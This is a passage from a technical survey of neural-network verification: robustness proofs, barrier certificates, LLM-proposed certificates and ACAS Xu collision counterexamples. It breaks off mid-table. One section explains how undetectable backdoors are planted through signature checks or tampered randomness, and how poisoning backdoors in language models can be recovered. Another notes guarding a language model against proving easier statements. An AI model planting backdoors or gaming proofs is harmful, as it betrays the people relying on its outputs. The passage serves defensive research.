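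The other three networks proved robust at confidences above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less. This result may mean very little for the income and law-school networks. They have only two possible answers, so their confidence is never below 0.5 and the threshold excludes only exact ties. If the proofs hold down to that threshold, the networks' answers can't depend on the numerical features. If they did, changing those features gradually would cross a boundary with two nearby inputs on opposite sides, both with confidence above 0.5. A network that gives everyone the most common answer would pass this test, and it would also be quite accurate on data where that answer is much more common than the other.

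The method handles only networks with two to five possible answers, because Marabou can't process the softmax function that computes the confidence. The researchers approximated it with straight-line pieces. The resulting error in the confidence is zero for two answers and about 0.17 for three, and their formula gives about 0.5 for ten.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen get further with images. Their tool, VHAGaR, works on classifiers for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. It defines confidence as the gap between the classifier's top score and the next highest, and looks for the lowest confidence above which a given alteration never changes the answer. It searches over all possible images, including noise, and gradually tightens upper and lower bounds on this threshold.

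In one experiment, VHAGaR took less than three hours to find the exact maximum confidence with which a network can classify an image as a 2 and then classify it as a 3 after a 3-by-3 square in the middle is blackened. Estimates from sampled images were only about a third of that value, so relying on them would mean trusting predictions that the black square can change. Across all the experiments, VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds were on average 1.9 apart after three hours, while Marabou's were 154.7 apart. Each result covers only one class and one kind of alteration.

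### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Verifiers generally treat a network as a long calculation and don't use knowledge of how it solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether that knowledge makes proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the method a trained network has learned.

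They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to test them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them. The attention a number receives grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the network copies it to the output.

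Using this structure, the researchers proved that if a network is correct on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it is also correct on the more varied sequences built from the same numbers, so a proof only has to check the simpler ones. Bounding parts of the network separately and assuming the worst about how they combine makes the proof even shorter.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
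|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding the bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking only the simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation than running them all and loses less than 5 percentage points. Bounding the parts separately reduces the computation by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

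Much of the difficulty comes from small irregularities in the weights that nobody can explain. Their effects largely cancel out in practice, but a proof must allow for the case where they all add up. For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect such errors to be an obstacle in deeper networks too. One remedy they suggest is to allow for typical errors instead of the worst case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

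These proofs cover the entire input domain, but they guarantee only average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.31 per cent leaves about 787,000 sequences on which the network might be wrong, and a "never" claim allows none. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof. Grading explanations may be the method's best use for now, since the main results concern one-layer networks on a toy task. The paper also lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

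### Planted backdoors

Extending a result from sampled inputs to the rest assumes that the system behaves similarly on both. An attacker can make this assumption false. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The bank tests the network on applications it has kept back, and the results are good. But the company has hidden a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

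The first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered network checks whether certain details of the application form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. For someone who can only query the two networks, finding an input on which they differ is as hard as forging a signature, so running more tests doesn't help the bank.

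A bank that can read the weights might notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from such a bank, for two simple kinds of network with a random hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data.

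Undetectable backdoors also limit what verifiers can do. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker had an undetectable backdoor for it. The attacker's classifier would have an adversarial example (a slightly altered input that gets the wrong answer) close to every input, so a sound verifier could not certify it. If the verifier were also efficient, it would almost always have to answer "unknown" for the honest classifier too, even though that classifier is robust, because a different verdict would distinguish the two.

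A complete sweep of a grid avoids the problem because it tests every input the network can receive, including any that would trigger a backdoor. For larger networks, Goldwasser and colleagues consider adding random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, to mask the attacker's small change. This works only if the defender knows how large the change can be, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that still works despite it.

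Many attackers have less control and can only add examples with chosen labels to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that backdoors planted this way can't have the same protection. The network has to learn the trigger from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule for what counts as a trigger. An attacker can't use examples to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from them.

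Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker could plant it and the defender could recover it. When it depended on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The result doesn't cover the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which enter through the random numbers or directly through the weights. The defender also needs examples of the trigger to start from, and the bank has none because all its tests came out clean.

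## Proving that a system stays safe over time

A network can give an acceptable output for every input and still be part of an unsafe system, because each output affects what the network receives next. For example, the claim that two aircraft stay apart is about the closed loop formed by the network and the aircraft, and it has no time limit.

Engineers prove such claims by induction on the system's state, which is the list of numbers (such as position, heading and speed) that determines what happens next, apart from outside disturbances. They look for a set of states that includes every starting state but no unsafe ones, and that the system can't leave.

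### The three conditions of a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate is a function *B* that gives each state a number. For a system that moves in steps, it has to meet three conditions:

1. *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every initial state *x*.
2. *B*(*x*) > 0 for every unsafe state *x*.
3. If *B*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *B* is also at most 0 at every state the system can reach from *x* in one step.

The system starts at a state where *B* is at most 0, and no step can make *B* positive, so *B* is at most 0 at every state the system reaches. Since *B* is positive at every unsafe state, the system never reaches one.

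For example, suppose a drone tries to follow a straight line, and *x* is its distance in metres to the right of the line (negative if it is to the left). At each step the controller halves the error and the wind adds a push *w*, so the next position is

*x*⁺ = 0.5*x* + *w*.

The drone starts within 0.5 metres of the line and is unsafe beyond 1 metre. A natural certificate is *B*(*x*) = |*x*| − *c*, which would show that the drone always stays within *c* metres of the line. If no push is larger than *d*, a drone within *c* metres of the line can be at most 0.5*c* + *d* metres from it after one step.

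| Largest push *d* | Farthest next position from within 0.8 | Farthest next position from within 1 | Is the drone safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | No |

With pushes of up to 0.3, the drone can't leave the band within 0.8, so this band is a certificate that the drone is safe. With pushes of up to 0.5, the same certificate fails because the drone can go from 0.8 to 0.9. The drone is still safe, though, because the band within 1 passes all three conditions. A failed certificate therefore doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. With pushes of up to 0.6, both bands fail and the drone can reach an unsafe position, since two pushes of 0.6 in the same direction take it from 0.5 to 0.85 and then to 1.025.

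A band works when 0.5*c* + *d* ≤ *c*, so *c* must be at least 2*d*. The largest push for which any band works is therefore exactly 0.5. If pushes can reach 0.51, the drone is unsafe, but it takes five pushes of nearly full strength in the same direction to move it past 1 metre. A test with random gusts would rarely produce them.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) cites a standard theorem that a system of this kind is safe against all allowed disturbances if and only if it has a barrier certificate. A safe system always has one because the function *B* that is 0 at every state the system can reach and 1 everywhere else meets all three conditions. Writing down this function requires already knowing which states the system can reach, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to find a certificate.

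### Systems that move continuously

A real drone moves continuously, so it has no "next" state. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, replace the third condition with one about the rate at which *B* changes as the system moves, known as the Lie derivative. If the state has coordinates *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the speed of the *i*-th coordinate, this rate is

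ℒ*B*(*x*) = Σᵢ (∂*B*/∂*x*ᵢ) · *f*ᵢ(*x*),

and it must be negative wherever *B*(*x*) = 0. To get from a state where *B* is at most 0 to one where it is positive, the system would have to cross the boundary *B* = 0 without *B* falling there, which this condition rules out. The third condition now needs checking only on the boundary.

An example from *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) is small enough to work through by hand. The state is a point (*x*, *y*) in the plane, and a dot means rate of change:

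*ẋ* = *y* + *u*

*ẏ* = −0.3*x* − 0.2(1 + cos *x*)*y* − 0.1*x*³ + *v*

The controller sets *u* and *v*, each between −1 and 1. The point starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). A language model proposed the controller *u* = −*x*/(1 + *x*²), *v* = −*y*/(1 + *y*²) and a certificate equivalent to *B* = *x*² + *y*² − 1, which is meant to show that the point stays inside the unit circle.

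The first two conditions are a matter of geometry. The starting disc lies inside the unit circle, and the unsafe disc comes no closer to the origin than 1.83. For the third, the rate of change of *B* works out as

−2*x*²/(1 + *x*²) − 2*y*²/(1 + *y*²) + (1.4 − 0.2*x*²)*xy* − 0.4(1 + cos *x*)*y*².

On the circle, *x*² + *y*² = 1. The first two terms then add up to at most −1, the third is at most 0.7 because *xy* is at most 1/2, and the last is never positive. So *B* falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the boundary, and the point can't get out. The proof covers infinitely many paths and doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

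### Control barrier functions

The certificates so far apply to a fixed controller. A control barrier function instead shows that a safe action is always available. In the drone example, pushes of 0.6 metres were too strong. But if the controller can also steer the drone up to 0.1 metres towards the line at each step, it can keep the drone within 1 metre of the line, because 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.

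Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, define these functions for continuous motion. The usual convention reverses the signs, so *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 marks the set the system should stay in. This set must contain no unsafe state, and at each of its states some allowed action must satisfy

*ḣ* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

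where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, for instance, *h* can fall by at most half its current value per second. The system can move quickly towards the boundary from far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and never crosses.

Choosing *h* takes some care. For a car approaching a stationary lorry, the obvious choice is the gap between them, but a car 10 metres away at 30 metres per second has a positive gap and no way to stop. If the brakes can slow the car by 6 m/s², a better choice is

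*h* = gap − speed²/12,

which subtracts the stopping distance. Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so *h* stays constant. Braking is then always an action that meets the condition.

A valid control barrier function doesn't show that a learned controller takes the safe action. Cao and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, which checks the certificate against a particular controller. An engineer who uses a control barrier function with an unverified controller needs another program to override the controller's unsafe actions.

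### Lyapunov functions and temporary increases

A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that a system stays close to a resting point if it starts close enough. The function *V* is 0 at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. If *V* strictly decreases everywhere except at the resting point, the system also returns there. In still air, *V*(*x*) = |*x*| works for the drone because its distance from the line halves at each step. In a steady wind that pushes it 0.3 metres per step, the drone settles 0.6 metres from the line, so no function can prove that it returns to the line. The barrier certificate still proves that the drone stays within 0.8 metres of the line.

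Once the system is in the set of states where *V* is at most some number *c*, it can't leave. If this set contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, the Lyapunov function also proves safety. Stability alone is not enough, since a system can pass through an unsafe state on its way back to rest. For example, suppose each step replaces a system's coordinates (*a*, *b*) with (2*b*, *a*/8). Starting from (0, 1), the system goes to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.25), and it keeps shrinking every two steps. The system is stable, but if any state with a coordinate above 1.5 is unsafe, it passes through an unsafe state at (2, 0).

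Now suppose that both coordinates start between −1 and 1 and that only values beyond 2 in size are unsafe. The system is then safe, but the square within 1 is not a valid certificate, because the system leaves it on the first step. A method called k-induction allows this kind of temporary increase. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use the following conditions for a number of steps *k* and an allowance ε:

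1. *B* ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. *B* > (*k* − 1)ε at every unsafe state.
3. A single step raises *B* by at most ε, from any state where *B* ≤ (*k* − 1)ε.
4. From any state where *B* ≤ 0, *B* is no higher after *k* steps than before.

Every *k* steps, *B* is back at 0 or below. In between, it can rise at most *k* − 1 times, by at most ε each time, so it never reaches an unsafe value. When *k* is 2, the third condition only has to hold where *B* ≤ 0. In the example, *B* can be the larger of |*a*| and |*b*|, minus 1. With *k* = 2 and ε = 1, |*a*| and |*b*| are at most 2 after one step and at most 0.25 after the second.

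The rectangle with |*a*| ≤ 2 and |*b*| ≤ 1 is also an ordinary certificate here. Every safe system has an ordinary certificate, by a theorem that Alavi and colleagues cite, so k-induction doesn't make more systems provable in principle. It lets a simpler function prove safety, but the verifier has to reason about *k* steps at once.

### Random disturbances

Some disturbances have no firm upper limit, only a distribution. A stochastic barrier certificate then limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state. In one common version, *B* is never negative, is at most γ at the start and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. The third condition concerns the average. From any state, the average value of *B* after one step may exceed its current value by at most *c*. Then

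P(unsafe within *N* steps) ≤ γ + *cN*.

We can show this by freezing the system as soon as it becomes unsafe. After *N* steps, the average of *B* is at most γ + *cN*. If the system becomes unsafe with probability *p*, those runs alone contribute at least *p* × 1 to the average, so *p* is at most γ + *cN*.

Suppose the drone starts within 0.1 metres of the line, and each push averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. With *B*(*x*) = *x*², γ is 0.01. The average of *B* after a step is 0.25*x*² + 0.0004, so *c* is 0.0004. Over 100 steps, the probability of straying more than 1 metre from the line is at most 0.01 + 0.04 = 5 per cent. After 2,475 steps the limit reaches 100 per cent and gives no information.

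The limit is correct but very loose. If the pushes follow a bell curve, leaving the safe band within 100 steps would take an excursion of over 40 standard deviations, which is practically impossible. But such pushes have no maximum size, so the drone is certain to leave the band eventually. It would therefore be false to claim that the drone never leaves the band, and an engineer has to state the probability that it leaves within a given time.

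### Training a network as a certificate

People can guess a certificate for a drone with one coordinate, but rarely for a system with six. An older method, sum-of-squares programming, searches for a certificate automatically, but Vertovec and colleagues explain that it generally works only when the certificate and the equations of motion are polynomials. A neural network can represent many more functions. This network only computes *B* and is separate from any network that controls the system.

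The usual procedure, counterexample-guided synthesis, alternates between training and verification:

1. Choose sample states and work out where each one leads in the next step.
2. Train the network to meet the certificate conditions at the samples.
3. Have a verifier search the whole state space for a violation.
4. If it finds one, add that state to the samples and train again. If it proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

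Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network breaks the conditions. For the ordinary case *k* = 1, the terms that Wooding and colleagues use amount to the averages of

- max(0, *B*(*s*) + η) over sampled initial states *s*,
- max(0, −*B*(*s*) + η) over sampled unsafe states, and
- max(0, *B*(*s*⁺) − *B*(*s*) + η) over all sampled states,

where *s*⁺ is the state that follows *s* and η is a small safety margin. The last term asks *B* not to rise anywhere, which is more than the proof needs. During training, nobody yet knows where *B* will end up below 0, so the loss can't be limited to that region.

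If the largest push on the drone is 0.5 and the network first learns the band within 0.8, the verifier returns the state 0.8 and the push 0.5 as a counterexample, and retraining widens the band. With pushes this strong, however, only a band that ends at exactly 1 works. Training would almost never reach exactly that value, so the loop could run forever even though the drone is safe. Learned certificates therefore need systems with some margin.

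Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine the two stages. They calculate the loss over whole regions instead of samples, using zonotopes to enclose every value that *B* and its rate of change can take there. If the loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold and no separate verification is needed. The boundary *B* = 0 is difficult to handle because it moves whenever training changes the network. To locate it in each round, the method repeatedly splits the state space and discards the pieces that provably contain no boundary point. Since the enclosures are larger than the true sets, a valid certificate can still have a positive loss.

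*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a neural network to approximate a value function, whose sign indicates whether the system can reach a target set within a time limit. Training alternates with verification until the network provably satisfies the function's defining equations to within a stated error over the entire domain. An engineer can use that error to calculate a set that is certain to contain every state from which the system could reach the target, though it may also contain others. If the target is dangerous, the engineer can treat the whole calculated set as dangerous.

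### How large the systems can be

This year's verification contest included a benchmark of learned safety certificates called cersyve. Its networks come from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), which reports verified certificates for nine common control tasks whose states have two to six dimensions. Each problem combines the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network with about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. For every state in a bounded state space, the verifier must prove that the certificate respects the safety constraints and that the system can't leave the safe set. A local robustness proof, by contrast, covers only inputs close to one example, such as a photograph.

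Ladner and colleagues report 12 problems with a combined time limit of about 0.3 hours. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved all 12, proving six and refuting six. The even split may be because the benchmark provides two versions of each certificate, one before and one after fine-tuning. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, also refuted six but proved none.

A second benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, is about the stability of a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has a state of six numbers. The network has 275 parameters. Each of the 80 problems asks whether a learned Lyapunov function meets its conditions on one ring-shaped region, where the function's value lies between two limits. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 and refuted 12, while no other tool proved any. The 12 counterexamples show that the function does not meet its conditions on those rings, but the drone could still be stable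 there.

Both benchmarks use neural networks to approximate at least some of the equations of motion. In LSNC-ReLU, a small network replaces the drone's physics because verifiers handle networks better than trigonometric functions. A proof about this network applies to a real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the drone's actual motion. The cersyve paper also says that real applications must account for this kind of error.

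Vertovec and colleagues address another bottleneck, the size of the certificate network. Checking the condition for continuous motion requires bounds on the network's output and on how steeply that output changes. Many earlier tools used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, but these became slow as networks grew. Vertovec and colleagues extend CROWN's straight-line bounds to the slopes and split the state space further wherever the bounds are too loose. In their experiments, this approach verified larger networks than the leading SMT-based methods could.

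Alavi and colleagues report results for far larger systems, including a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. They reach this scale by considering only monotone systems, in which raising any number in the state or the disturbance never lowers any number in the next state. The unsafe set must also be "upper-closed", meaning that if a state is unsafe, so is any state whose numbers are all at least as high. On a road network, for example, adding cars never turns a dangerous level of congestion into a safe one.

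With these two properties, one simulation can cover a whole box of states. If the system stays safe when it starts at the box's highest corner under the largest disturbance, it stays safe when it starts anywhere else in the box. The drone's equation is monotone, so a single calculation, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1, proves that it never drifts more than 1 metre to the right. Drifting too far left is also dangerous, so the drone's full unsafe set is not upper-closed, but a mirror-image calculation covers that side.

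Under mild assumptions about how the boxes divide the state space, the number of simulations grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. The method requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state and knowledge that the system is monotone, but not the system's equations. Alavi and colleagues add that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. Such embeddings often track upper and lower limits separately, as interval bounds do, so the proof may fail even when the system is safe.

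### Certificates proposed by language models

In LLM2Cert, Cao and colleagues' system, a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, a controller. A quick test on sample states rejects obvious failures. The system then sends each remaining condition to an SMT solver or to Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if a small trusted program can check every step. If a check fails, the model receives the counterexample or error message and tries again.

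For the point in the plane, SMT solvers quickly proved the first two conditions and showed that the controls stay within their limits. They did not prove the condition on the boundary, which contains a cosine. Some of the solvers don't support cosines, and dReal requires bounds on the variables, which this state space doesn't have. The only other solver, cvc5, timed out after 30 seconds. A language model then wrote a Lean proof based on the argument above. Lean rejected the first two attempts and accepted the third.

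Even where dReal applies, its answers can be inconclusive. When asked for a counterexample, it may report only that one exists if the conditions are loosened by a small amount δ. The original condition could still be true, so LLM2Cert passes such cases to Lean. To prevent the language model from proving an easier statement, LLM2Cert lets it write only the proof, and an audit rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra assumptions.

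Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems about safety and stability. They first reduced 233 published examples to 80 distinct systems, then added larger and more difficult ones because most published examples had few dimensions and simple equations. Of the 105 problems, 25 have five or more state variables. LLM2Cert found and fully verified certificates for 81 problems (77 per cent), compared with about 60 per cent when the model had a single attempt without feedback. For 22 of those 81 certificates, SMT solvers alone couldn't finish the proof.

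The other 24 problems remain open. The method also requires someone to supply the equations of motion, and the proof applies only to those equations.

### Certificates for systems with unknown equations

Wooding and colleagues want to do without known equations and verify a system from one recorded run. They assume that each next state is a fixed combination of known terms,

*x*⁺ = *A* · *D*(*x*),

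where *D*(*x*) is a list of candidate terms, such as *x*, *x*² and cos *x*, and *A* is a table of unknown coefficients. Let *D*₀ contain the values of these terms at each recorded step, and *X*₁ the states that followed, so that *X*₁ = *A* · *D*₀. If the recording is varied enough, there is a matrix *Q* for which *D*₀ · *Q* is the identity matrix. Then

*X*₁ · *Q* = *A* · *D*₀ · *Q* = *A*,

which recovers the coefficients exactly. An SMT solver can now check a neural certificate against the reconstructed equations as if someone had supplied them.

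The proof depends on three assumptions. The recording must contain no measurement noise. It must also be varied enough for *Q* to exist, which can be checked from the data and requires at least as many samples as there are terms in the list. Finally, the list must include every term in the true equations, although extra terms do no harm.

A small example shows what can happen when the list is incomplete. Suppose the true rule is *x*⁺ = 0.5*x* + *x*³, but the list contains only *x* and *x*². A recording that starts at 0.2 continues with 0.108 and about 0.0553. The formula

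*x*⁺ = 0.4784*x* + 0.308*x*²

reproduces both steps. According to this formula, a system that starts within 0.9 of zero never gets beyond 1, and a verifier can prove it. But from 0.9, where the formula predicts 0.68, the real system jumps to 1.18.

One more recorded step would reveal the mistake, but only as a discrepancy of about 0.0004, which ordinary measurement noise could easily hide. Wooding and colleagues note that earlier work offers ways to handle noisy data, and that some related methods allow missing terms if their size has a known limit. The recording alone can't establish that limit, because another missing term could be tiny at every recorded state and large elsewhere.

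## Combining component guarantees, and why ACAS Xu failed

To prove that a barrier certificate is valid, an engineer needs equations for the whole closed loop. Nobody can write these equations for a drone that locates itself with a camera and a neural network, because they would have to describe every picture the camera might take. Engineers instead prove something about each component and combine the results, but this can fail, as it did for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Researchers proved many facts about its networks' individual decisions, yet simulated aircraft that followed those decisions came dangerously close to each other.

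### The assume-guarantee rule

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩ for the statement that any system that contains component *M* and satisfies assumption *A* also has property *P*. The simplest rule for two components is:

If ⟨*A*, *M*₁, *P*⟩ and ⟨true, *M*₂, *A*⟩, then ⟨true, *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂, *P*⟩.

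Here *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ means the two components running together, and "true" means there is no assumption. One proof shows that the first component is safe if *A* holds, and another shows that the second component makes *A* hold.

Take the drone that follows a straight line, and suppose it now estimates its distance from the line with a camera. If *x* is the true distance in metres, *e* the error in the estimate and *w* the push of the wind, the controller corrects by half the estimate, and the next position is

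*x*⁺ = *x* − 0.5(*x* + *e*) + *w* = 0.5*x* − 0.5*e* + *w*.

The wind pushes the drone by at most 0.3 metres per step, and the drone must stay within 1 metre of the line. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.4 metres, a drone within 1 metre of the line is at most 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1 metre away after the next step. This proves the first half of the rule without any knowledge of the network. The second half requires a proof that the camera and network are always accurate to within 0.4 metres.

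That assumption is stricter than it has to be. The drone stays safe exactly when

*x* − 1.4 ≤ *e* ≤ *x* + 1.4.

When the drone is on the line, the estimate can be wrong by up to 1.4 metres either way. When the drone is one metre to the right of the line, the estimate can be up to 2.4 metres too far right, but only 0.4 metres too far left. Păsăreanu and colleagues call such a condition the weakest assumption, because the first component is safe with a given partner if and only if the partner satisfies it. Their algorithm computes the weakest assumption for finite-state systems by working backwards from the unsafe states.

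The same rule can divide a single network. If 20 neurons can bend within a region, a verifier may have to check 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of cases. Cutting the network into two halves with 10 such neurons each reduces this to at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048, if someone finds a suitable condition on the numbers that pass between the halves. For the claim that relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 1) is at most 1.5, the weakest sufficient condition is that the first neuron's output exceeds the second's by at most 1.5, which just restates the claim. A useful condition must be strong enough to prove the claim from the second half, yet easy to prove for the first.

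### Assumptions that support nothing

The most common flaw is an undischarged assumption, which means nobody has proved that the other component satisfies it. In the motorway example, the limit on how hard the car in front can brake was such an assumption.

Guarantees can also be circular. Suppose two carmakers each guarantee that their car will stay in its lane as long as the car beside it does. If the two cars are side by side and both leave their lanes at the same moment, neither carmaker has broken its guarantee, because each guarantee applied only while the other car stayed in its lane.

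Adding time steps to the promises fixes the argument. Each car must stay in lane at step *t* + 1 if the other was in lane at every step up to *t*. If both start in lane, induction shows that both stay there. This fix does not work for liveness. Two drivers at a junction who each promise to go once the other has gone will wait forever.

A third mistake is to prove a condition on one decision when the goal depends on a sequence of decisions. The sequence can lead to a collision even if each decision looks reasonable.

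### The ten ACAS Xu requirements

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) set the ten requirements that made ACAS Xu a standard test for verifiers. Each of ACAS Xu's 45 networks handles one combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The possible advisories are clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

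| Requirement | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all |
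| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held |
| 10. Intruder far away, for a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |

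Of these 171 checks (the contest's version has 186), 130 succeeded, 36 found a counterexample and five ran out of time.

Thirty-five of the 36 failures concern the second requirement. In these cases, the networks can rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away, because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the fault lay in the requirement. The remaining failure, of the eighth requirement, was a real disagreement with the lookup table the networks were meant to reproduce, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

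None of the ten properties requires the aircraft to stay apart. Six of them (1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10) mainly guard against unnecessary or inconsistent turns. The third sounds most like a safety requirement, but it applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. They are closing at over 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second, and a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If the two are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises.

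Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved that following the advisories prevents collisions. They suggested checking this by combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022) carried out such an analysis in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed conditions that were easy for the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft receiving the advice (the "ownship") also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly. A system that is unsafe even under these conditions cannot be safe in general.

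An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally when they have no vertical separation. Since the starting situations are so numerous, Bak and Tran began with the collisions and worked backwards:

1. Divide all collision states into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advisory.
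2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round each possible earlier situation to a grid and run the networks on it. Discard the situation if they would not have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the remaining situations. If none remain, no encounter can end in this cell. If one lies beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

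The second step can be exact because simple linear equations describe the motion over one second at a fixed turn rate, and these equations can be run in reverse. The rounding resembles that of a Safety Net, but here it is used to check the closed loop rather than agreement with a table.

A path found this way leads to a collision in the rounded system, but the original system may still avoid it. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each path on the original networks without rounding. If no collision occurred, they made the grid finer and tried again.

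The first grid had steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Covering the collision states took 1,267,200 cells, the product of 4 blocks of positions, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion. The search usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute.

In one case, the ownship is flying at 114 feet per second and the intruder is coming up behind it at 1,100. Without the system's advice, they would stay on their starting courses and pass more than 4,000 feet apart. The system first advises "clear of conflict", then a series of right turns that take the ownship back into the intruder's path. After 61 seconds, they are 254 feet apart, close enough to count as a collision.

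In another, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the slow ownship still ends up 309 feet from it. The networks commanded a weak right turn for over half a minute. With the same starting positions and speeds, a steady strong left turn from first contact would have kept the ownship more than 4,000 feet from the intruder's path, so the range was already sufficient without the increase that Bak and Tran suggest as a possible remedy.

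In a third counterexample, which lasts 159 seconds, the fault seems to lie at the boundary between components. The networks receive the intruder's bearing as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees. When an intruder passes directly behind the ownship, this number jumps from one end of the range to the other, even though the intruder has barely moved. At that moment, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and a near collision follows. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause. A check on a single decision would miss this, because each advisory might be acceptable on its own.

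### What random simulation missed

Developers had tested the original compressed system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size for each kind of vertical motion, using their own ideal conditions and random starting states from the whole operating range.

| Vertical motion | Unsafe runs per 1.5 million | Fastest ownship in an unsafe random run | Fastest ownship in a counterexample from the backward search |
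|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the same altitude | 17.07 | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
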